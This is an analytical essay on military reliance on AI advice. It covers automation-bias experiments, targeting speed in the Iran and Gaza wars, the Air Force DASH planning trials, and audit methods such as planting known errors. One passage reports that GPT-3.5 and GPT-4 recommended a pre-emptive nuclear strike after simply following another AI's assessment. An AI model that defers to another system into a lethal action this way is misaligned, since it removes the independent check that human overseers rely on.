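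Participants on average got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so many of them also had good reason to want help. Those who got none right later changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. It makes sense for people who are bad at a task to take more advice, and they could not know that the advice in this experiment was no better than chance.

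People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when they read that the AI adviser had undergone extensive testing. This description had less effect on people with below-average trust. An institution that publishes good test results may therefore fail to persuade the people who most under-trust its system.

### What the West Point figures measure

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the AI's advice on the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could work out the right answer alone.

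| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The paper concludes that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians, and that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. Checking the denominators supports the first conclusion but undermines the second.

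The 3.9 percent figure understates by half the chance that a cadet will follow wrong advice, because the 516 trials behind it seem to include right advice as well as wrong. Each cadet saw five of the easier pictures, and in four of the nine experimental conditions an AI gave either right or wrong advice, at one of two levels of testing. That makes about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table, and only about half of those involved wrong advice. In those trials, cadets followed the wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, so the cadets still did better. The paper's regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

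The figures for rejecting right advice have a worse problem. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have contained right advice, so 229 rejections would mean cadets turned down almost 90 percent of it. But the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting the AI's advice when they had already given the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed.

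During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. If they did equally well in the 258 trials, only about 60 of those began with a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected. Most of the 229 "rejections" would then have been cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The paper says that it kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent are therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, and their similarity does not show that cadets and civilians are equally averse.

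It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They were much better at the task to begin with than the civilians, who got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to follow a wrong one. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the cadets' advantage.

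The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became an everyday tool in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but the experiment measures how people respond to something called AI, and those responses may well have changed. The cadets also came from one academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Military education may explain part of the gap, as the paper suggests, but the study did not randomly assign people to receive it.

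The cadets responded more than the civilians to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training, while the civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables put overall switching about twice as high as its text does, so these rates are more useful for comparison than as absolute levels.) A calibrated user should pay attention to test results, but relying on them depends on the reports being honest. In this experiment the adviser was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by responding to them.

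### When people prefer a human source

Israeli personnel were wary of AI when deciding whether to approve a strike, a graver decision than identifying an aircraft in a picture. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

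Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the more detailed version showed three items of source data for each strike. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

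Preferring a human source is under-trust only if the AI is at least as accurate. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 96 percent of the time and the software 90 percent. For a strike on an isolated launcher, where few people could be hurt, she requires 80 percent certainty and accepts either source. For a strike on a crowded street, she requires 95 percent and accepts only the human one. Much like the participants, she prefers people only when the collateral damage would be high, yet she applies the same rule to both strikes. She under-trusts the software only if it is right more than 90 percent of the time, and comparing approval rates can't show whether it is.

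The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. If participants approved too many strikes from both sources, a comparison between the sources would not reveal it. To find out, researchers would have to include strikes they know to be mistakes and count how often participants approve them.

More detail probably closed the gap because participants could judge the target itself instead of guessing how reliable its source was. According to the abstract, the detail also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a smaller gap is an improvement only if people still reject bad recommendations, and designers would want to know whether they do before adding such detail to a real screen.

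Another reader of Schneier's post found the result hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli operators had approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early accounts of approvals within seconds, but the reader also suggested, reasonably, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the study as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so careless answers had no lethal consequences.

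In real operations, a commander may not know that AI was involved. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Commanders cannot favour human analysts or discount the software unless they know which produced a report.

### What people can see for themselves

Sometimes AI makes no measurable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. They could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those produced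 by image-recognition software, and others had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly, but the object in the stranger's hand often did. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of one set of clips, trainees were right about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he held a camera. A correct label could have helped a lot there, but apparently it didn't. In the sharper version of the other set, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time, which left little to improve.

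Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes more than a label. They also told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them all. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a change of around ten percentage points in either direction. The labels only named objects, and software that recommended shooting might have had more influence.

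Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that found a large effect in an experiment on nuclear warning. In the experiment, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

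In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those whose AI had made one obvious mistake earlier.

For a group of 113, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The true rate with a reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 48 percent, so "more than three times as many" is a rough figure. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human expert, which people might have followed just as readily.

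The 11 who launched still had little basis for doing so. By the arithmetic for trials without a failure, four good assessments in a row can't rule out an error rate of 50 percent. Even if the AI's 67 percent was exactly right, it was far below the 99.9 percent required for a launch in the earlier example of action thresholds. Tao found that participants tended to launch once they thought an attack was more than about 61 percent likely. They trusted the AI too much and, separately, had too low a threshold for acting.

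The group that had seen the AI fail avoided the mistake, and Tao proposes showing operators such failures in training. But the AI's advice was wrong in the only test case, so people who had learned to ignore the AI completely would have passed as easily as people who had weighed its advice. Those who ignored it completely would also have ignored a true warning.

Tao gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis when it had no AI assessment. When given an assessment from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to test whether an AI that checks another AI will simply follow it.

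The contrast with Australia may be due to what people could check. The trainees could look at the stranger's hands, while Tao's participants had to weigh 25 indicators under time pressure, with a ready-made summary beside them. The two experiments differed in so many other ways that they can't establish this explanation.

### What people say about their trust

Questionnaires are easier to run than experiments on behaviour, but it can be hard to tell what they measure. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint design, in which each person rates several descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. The officers read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a major war and rated their trust in each. Modern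 War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 responses and more than 800 ratings, and says the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths mattered most, with average trust falling to 0.47 in the descriptions with the most deaths. International regulation raised trust, although it is little evidence of how well a particular machine works.

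The officers' idea of trust therefore included approval of what the technology did and who supervised it. Someone can be certain that a weapon will work as promised and still object to its use. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." If the officer meant this literally, no test result could change that view. The survey helps predict which systems officers will welcome, but it can't show whether their trust is calibrated, and it did not record what they do with a system's output.

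US Army researchers have had trouble with questionnaires too. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote a questionnaire for soldiers because existing ones came mostly from civilians and young personnel with little operational experience. Their statistical analysis suggested that the new questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", possibly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The team also recorded soldiers with body cameras and microphones, and measured their reliance on the machines in a virtual environment.

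A more direct method would be to ask an operator for a number: "Of the next 100 objects this software marks as vehicles in these conditions, how many will really be vehicles?" The institution can then compare her answer with the test results. Her answer doesn't show what she will do when the software marks something, so the institution also has to watch her decisions.

### Why live use needs its own measurement

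None of these experiments can measure how often a real unit follows wrong advice. In the aircraft task the advice was wrong half the time, whereas a fielded system might be wrong one time in twenty. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff who have worked with a good system for months may therefore over-rely on it more than a cadet over-relies on the advice in a 12-minute survey.

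Real danger could make people more careful, or leave them too tired and frightened to check anything. Tao lists reasons to expect either effect. The aircraft experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because participants always had to answer before any advice appeared. In a real operations room, someone may never look at a vehicle that the software failed to mark.

### Logging the first judgement

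A unit can borrow the basic design of the aircraft experiment for its daily work. For a sample of cases, the screen hides the AI's advice until the analyst enters an answer. It then shows the advice and records the final decision, and auditors add the correct answer when they learn it. The log should also include the software version, the AI's confidence score and the age of the data on the screen. Without such records, nobody can reconstruct a case like the school in Minab.

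Suppose a log covers 1,000 yes-or-no cases with known answers:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Analyst changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |

The analysts' final decisions matched the AI's advice in 955 of 1,000 cases, but they had reached the same answer on their own in 790 of those, so the match rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping. Their reliance shows only in the 210 cases where they first disagreed with the AI. They switched to its answer 80 percent of the time when it was right and 75 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

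The AI still helped the analysts, who were right in 82 percent of cases alone and 89.5 percent with the AI. The AI alone was right in 91 percent. A manager might be satisfied with the improvement or withdraw the system over the 45 spoiled answers, depending on which figure they saw. With the log, the manager can instead investigate the narrower question of what the analysts could have noticed in the 60 cases where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

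Asking analysts for their own answer before they see the AI's would use up much of the time the AI saves if done in every case, but a random one case in twenty may be enough. Being asked may also change how analysts work, since some will look harder and others will defend their first answer because they have committed to it. If analysts agree with the AI much less often in the sampled cases than in the rest, the audit is probably making them look more independent than they usually are.

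This method doesn't work when the software chooses what people see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns of AI-enabled workflows that determine which options reach a commander. A commander may judge each option carefully and still never learn what the software left out. To find these omissions, auditors can give analysts a random sample of the raw images or reports, including those the software ranked low, with all marks and rankings removed. Anything the analysts find that the software passed over is a miss that wouldn't appear in a record of acceptances.

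### Planting known errors

In live work, auditors often never learn whether the system's advice was right, and a good system makes too few mistakes to show much about how people rely on it. Auditors may need 100 pieces of wrong advice to estimate the share that people follow to within about ten percentage points. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time takes 2,000 cases to produce that many, but auditors can run an exercise in which 20 percent of the advice is wrong and need only 500.

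If auditors plant many errors in an exercise, the unit will become more suspicious than it is in normal work, and its members will seem better at catching errors than they usually are. Auditors could spread the errors over many exercises, or run some sessions at the system's normal error rate and compare the results.

The errors should resemble those the system and its data produce. Auditors might label a tractor as a launcher, remove the mark from a real launcher, or include a target record that is ten years out of date. Auditors should also include advice that looks strange but is right. Otherwise a unit could pass by rejecting everything unusual, just as a unit could pass Tao's test by ignoring the AI.

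All of this belongs in exercises on separate equipment. If a planted target found its way into an operational database, someone might strike it.

### Recording reasons

People who override the system should choose a reason from a short list and add a line in their own words. Suppose the system is wrong 5 percent of the time. If overrides that cite a second sensor prove right 60 percent of the time, the second sensor is well worth consulting. If those that cite a general feeling prove right only 5 percent of the time, they are no better than overriding at random. The institution can then learn which doubts to encourage, and the developers get a list of real weaknesses.

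Auditors should ask users to give reasons for a sample of the recommendations they accept, as well as for overrides. If only overrides require a form, accepting is easier, and the audit will lead tired users to rely on the system too much, which is the problem it is meant to detect.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends that a responsible AI officer in each unit document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. People will probably record their reasons more honestly if the records don't count against them in promotion reviews. The records should stay attached to the intelligence as it moves up the chain of command, so that a general can see whether an analyst, software or both produced a report, and whether anyone disagreed.

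Drafts from language models are harder to audit. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, observes that people can in principle check whether software identified a vehicle correctly, but that generative AI for analysis and planning poses a different challenge. Still, a plan contains claims that someone can check, such as a bridge's capacity or a satellite image's date. In an exercise, auditors can introduce an error into one of these claims in a machine-written draft and count how many staff officers correct it before it reaches the commander. They should also count how often officers wrongly change correct claims in unaltered drafts.

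## Deciding what to do with the time that AI saves

Asking analysts for a first answer, planting errors and recording reasons all take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armed forces buy AI. In a March 2026 statement quoted in a CSET study published this year, Admiral Cooper said that AI tools could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. The time saved can help people catch mistakes, but only if somebody sets it aside for checking. So far, armed forces seem to have used much of it to make more decisions.

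### How speed could expose a false warning

Horowitz argues that faster detection of a launch could give leaders time to expose a false warning. He explains the benefit using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is rapid, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Faster missiles shorten the time between launch and impact, and software could restore some of that time for System 2 thinking. Leaders would then feel less pressure to strike first.

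General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, expressed a similar hope in October 2024. He said AI could inform leaders faster but must never decide for them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division in practice, with AI entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command while policy keeps it out of launch decisions.

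AI's speed helps people catch errors only if processing was the bottleneck, they spend the saved time on checking, they have independent evidence to check against, and they know when to doubt the system.

Processing was the bottleneck in much targeting work. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If an analyst has 100 minutes for a target and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 17, she can study the target for 83 minutes instead of 3. The software may also remove some errors directly, since staff no longer have to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

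Other work is slow for different reasons. CSET found that the main obstacle in two further processes, ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, was access to data. Much of this data sits in slides and spreadsheets at individual units, so a faster model saves little time if planners still have to wait for someone to send it.

Extra time helps people catch an error only if they have independent evidence to check, just as a second sensor helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. At Minab, more time would have helped if someone had used it to open a recent satellite image rather than to reread the old record. People also need a reason to check. Petrov had one in 1983 because he expected a real attack to be much larger than the one his warning system reported.

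Speed is sometimes valuable even when nobody checks the AI's output. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI cut the time for threat intelligence to reach American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who gets such a warning can turn away at once, and little is lost if it was false. But false warnings arrive just as quickly, so this example doesn't show that speed exposes errors.

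### Five extra minutes in a missile attack

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a country wants to be able to launch its own missiles before it lands. New software cuts the assessment of the warning from 8 minutes to 3. The other figures in this timetable are invented to illustrate how the time is used.

| Step | Before | With faster assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and send the data | 2 min | 2 min |
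| Officers assess the warning | 8 min | 3 min |
| Leaders join a call and hear a briefing | 4 min | 4 min |
| Leaders check and decide | 10 min | 15 min |
| The order goes out and the missiles launch | 6 min | 6 min |

The leaders must decide by minute 24 in either case, but they can start at minute 9 instead of minute 14. Suppose each check takes 4 minutes, staff can do only one at a time, and the leaders need the last 2 minutes to decide. The staff could then do three checks instead of two. They might call the radar crews, look at the raw sensor data, or find out whether someone has fed an exercise into the live system by mistake.

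If each check catches 80 percent of false alarms and the checks fail independently, two checks let 4 percent of false alarms through and three let through 0.8 percent. Spending five minutes on the third check therefore cuts the false alarms that get through to a fifth. But if the third check uses the same data as one of the others, it may leave the figure at 4 percent.

Saving five minutes does not make a missile appear on radar any sooner. Suppose warheads from a real attack would come into radar range at minute 12. On the old timetable, the leaders know what the radar shows when they begin to deliberate, but on the new one they begin three minutes before the radar can confirm or contradict the satellite data. They lose nothing by waiting for the radar, but if they act at once, they decide on less evidence than the slower process would have given them.

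That danger is real because, as Horowitz also says, speed makes people more likely to rely on rapid judgement. People who receive a confident assessment after five minutes may feel they have to answer immediately, even though the deadline is still nineteen minutes away.

Five minutes is also too short to find the cause of a fault. In 1980 the faulty component at NORAD produced false warnings over a period of nine days. Leaders in a crisis may learn that the evidence conflicts, but they will probably have to decide without knowing why.

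The benefit also depends on the length of the missile's flight. Everything except the leaders' own deliberation takes 20 minutes on the old timetable and 15 on the new one. If a submarine close to the coast fires a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leaders have no time to decide even with the faster software. If the flight takes 18 minutes, they have three minutes to decide, where previously they had none. If an opponent replaces its 30-minute missiles with ones that arrive in 25, the leaders have 10 minutes with the software, the same as they had against the older missiles without it.

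### Where the saved time goes

Besides opponents speeding up, the other objection to the hopeful argument is that an institution tends to use the time it saves to do more work. In May 2026 the US Air Force and Space Force tested a set of AI planning tools in Las Vegas, in an experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, the job of matching forces to a target or problem. With the tool, the team completed five or six taskings in that time.

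Each tasking took about ten minutes, so the team could instead have done two in the hour, spent 20 minutes checking each one, and still doubled its output. The captain said the tool's options were accurate, and if so, doing more taskings was a reasonable use of the hour. But the article gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether more checking would have been better.

In the 18th Airborne Corps, too, after about 20 people using Maven had matched a cell of more than 2,000, Army leaders set a new goal of a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed, CSET reports. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Dismissing an obvious mistake can take less time, which leaves more for other decisions, but the goal still leaves little time to recheck any of them.

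The corps also paid attention to accuracy. AFCEA reports that at a 2024 conference, General Cogbill warned that AI models could lead people to the wrong conclusion and gave Maven a "C". The corps tried to deal with inaccuracies through regular checkups, which it called "1,000 decisions an hour". Naming an accuracy check after a speed target suggests that the two aims are hard to keep apart.

Competition makes restraint harder. Horowitz explains that militaries want to act at "machine speed" so they can move before an opponent has finished responding to the last move. A country that fears losing a conventional war within hours may then prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone, or authorize field commanders in advance to use them. Either step leaves less time to find an error. Both sides could therefore end up with less time to think, even if they adopted faster software partly to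 gain it.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, thinks that tempo also changes the quality of approval. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that judgement risks becoming "procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Marijan recommends giving operators training as well as the time and authority to question outputs. The argument is plausible but rests on reasoning and recent events rather than on measurements of how approval changes with pace.

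### A thousand targets in one day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, compared with more than 14 minutes if there were 100 targets.

Those 86 seconds measure workload and don't show that anyone approved a target that fast. Many reviewers may have shared the work. Staff had probably vetted many of the targets months or years before the war, and a planner on the day may only have needed to confirm that nothing had changed. But reviewers also have to look at the targets they reject, so if they turned down one candidate for each one they accepted, they would have had 2,000 to review.

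If every target gets ten minutes, reviewing a thousand targets in a day takes about 167 hours of work. That requires seven reviewers on duty round the clock, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people have to review each target separately, it requires 42. The 18th Airborne Corps's comparison implies that software had freed nearly 2,000 people from one targeting cell, and 21 is about 1 percent of them. Staff numbers would therefore have allowed ten minutes per target on the busiest day of the war.

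Finding qualified people is harder, since a reviewer must be able to interpret imagery, know the region and have the right clearances. Ten minutes may also be far too little time to assess a building in a city. But the calculation weakens the claim that human review is impossible at this pace. An institution that gives each target a few seconds has usually made a choice about staffing, even if it did so unknowingly.

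At the campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have had a little over four minutes for each target. Spending ten minutes on each would have required two or three reviewers at a time. The pressure was greatest on the first day, the day of the strike on the school in Minab.

Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, and he expects mistakes as a result. Larry Lewis, another former official O'Connor spoke to, puts less weight on the moment of approval. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer after the strike, because without that check an institution can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Saved time could also go to these checks, and that time is easier to protect because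 nothing in the field has to wait for them.

According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper told officials in July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If so, the United States had few targets left that were worth striking, and finding them faster was of limited use. The remaining candidates were presumably less valuable on average, which is a reason to demand more certainty about each of them.

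### What more targets do to restraint and error

Shereshevsky argues, in joint work with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, that a high volume of targets is a problem even if every target is lawful. The law of war forbids some attacks but doesn't oblige anyone to carry out the rest. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find and hit them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Once capacity no longer limits them, armies can move closer to attacking every target the law allows.

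Producing more targets also produces more errors if the error rate stays the same. An AI system that generates 50 targets a day generates 18,250 a year. If 5 percent are wrong, it makes more than 900 mistakes a year, compared with 5 for a human process that generates 100 targets a year at the same error rate. To keep the number of mistakes at 5, the AI system's error rate would have to fall to about 0.03 percent. A ministry can therefore say truthfully that its new system is more accurate than the old one even though more people are killed by mistake.

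Shereshevsky presents the argument about restraint as theory, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems. Israel and Hamas were already hostile before any software was involved. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the sceptics some support. It examined the first American uses of AI for targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing alone cannot show that AI caused the increase, since a change in the number of strikes or the rules for them could have the same effect.

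### The dispute over approval times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender. In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an account based on unnamed intelligence sources. According to Longreads (2024), one source described people as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The same account says that early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. Earlier practice, according to Fortune (2024), allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment that the target was a senior Hamas operative. In a separate report cited by The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

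The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. A military spokesman added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target, and that the military's database was not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found that distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas.

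The military has also said that its tools, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, the NZ Herald reports. The military's own page on the subject (IDF, 2024) presents them as a way to make operations more precise. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two scholars, Renic and Schwarz, who concluded from the press reports that the point of such systems was "target expansion, not refinement".

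The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because one describes what some people say they did and the other mostly describes what directives require. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a name even when a rule requires an independent examination. Another analyst may already have done that examination, or the source's experience may have been unusual. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports. The military has not released logs of what each officer opened and for how long, which would settle much of the question.

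If the reports are right, 20 seconds was enough for little more than checking that the target was a man. That check can catch an error only when the software has marked a woman, so it would miss a man who has the same name as a fighter or has inherited a fighter's phone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes the claim that the military tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10 percent, and adds that the same processing power could in theory have helped analysts build a fuller picture of each target.

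Whether a longer review of each name was feasible depends on its length. Press accounts report tens of thousands of names, and this estimate assumes 30,000. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in 167 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 5,000 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in under two weeks. At three hours each, which is closer to a real investigation, the same analysts would need more than seven months. The officer who called full review unfeasible may have meant reviews of that length, but many lengths between 20 seconds and three hours were also possible.

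### Speed and errors in the Air Force's planning trials

Planning is easier to study than targeting, because nobody dies when a trial goes wrong. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools for military crews. Unusually, officials have published some information about errors as well as speed.

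| Trial | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | AI made planning about seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | Accuracy "on par" with people, but some plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |
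| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure given |

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that AI was as accurate as people in DASH-2, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both accounts may be right, since people can also produce plans that aren't viable.

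Claude said the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software matching a heat-seeking weapon to a target in cloudy weather. A planner who doesn't know the weapon could study the plan for an hour and miss an error that one who does would spot in seconds.

DASH-2 also illustrates how staff could use the saved time. Suppose a commander still allows the full 16 minutes. The software takes 8 seconds, which leaves the staff 95 seconds to check each of the ten plans, or more than five minutes for each of the best three. If 70 percent of plans are valid and they fail independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the three will work, and the staff only have to recognise which. If the commander instead expects a plan within a minute because the software can produce one, the staff have to take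 the first on the list, which has a 30 percent chance of failing.

Here too, AI can produce more output than people can check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody can read 6,000 plans, so which ones people see depends on the ranking, and they are likely to miss a good plan far down the list.

The DASH-3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* are the most impressive, but several things made the software look better. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. The company behind the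 best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The "under a minute" figure excludes that preparation, which someone would have to do in a real crisis. The 97 percent is also the result for the best of several tools, and a buyer would want to see results for the others.

Drafting these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan it can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would save 18 minutes out of more than four hours, or about 7 percent. The Air Force also wants to speed up the other steps, which would save far more time but remove chances for someone to notice a mistake.

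The results of DASH-3 leave it unclear who should check the tool's plans. People whose own plans were valid less than half the time would struggle to improve on a tool that is right 97 times in 100. They would do better than accepting every plan only if they were more than 32 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. For unfamiliar problems, staff would probably make better use of the saved minutes by calling a specialist.

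Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial that led the Air Force's lead researcher to conclude that good human-machine teams can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The article doesn't give the number of software errors the operators then caught, so readers can't tell whether they used the freed attention for checking.

The laboratory experiments on aircraft recognition and nuclear warning can't show whether fewer people would have followed the AI's bad advice if they had had five more minutes, because everyone in them had to decide within seconds or a couple of minutes.

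An institution could test whether its staff catch more errors in AI-written plans when they have more time to review them. It could give the same plans, some with planted errors, to two randomly chosen groups of staff, allowing one group two minutes per plan and the other seven. If the longer limit raised the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 percent, about 100 flawed plans in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If both groups caught the same share, the staff would need better evidence or more expertise rather than more time.

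### Ways to protect the saved time

A fixed minimum review time is the easiest rule to write. The software could refuse to accept an approval until ten minutes after a reviewer opens the file. This prevents rubber-stamping in 20 seconds, but a tired reviewer can still wait ten minutes and approve without checking. The rule works better if the reviewer must also complete a particular check in that time, such as opening an image less than a month old. The institution must also have enough reviewers for the peak. If 1,000 targets arrive in the first six hours of a war instead of over a whole day, it needs 28 reviewers working at once instead of seven to give each target ten minutes.

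The same reviewers are better used if they spend more time on targets where a mistake could do more harm. Suppose that of 1,000 targets, 800 are isolated launchers, 150 are near a few buildings and 50 are in crowded areas. Reviewers could spend 3 minutes on each launcher, 15 minutes on each target near buildings and two hours on each target in a crowded area. That would take 10,650 minutes, compared with 10,000 if they spent ten minutes on every target. Each target in a crowded area would get twelve times as long as it would with equal time for all.

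The sorting is the weak point, because if software assigns the category from the target record, an error in that record can also reduce the time reviewers spend on the target. A school that the database lists as part of a naval base would go into the three-minute group. The sorting therefore has to use something other than the record's label, such as the record's age or a fresh image of the surroundings, and reviewers should give a few randomly chosen low-stakes targets the full two hours.

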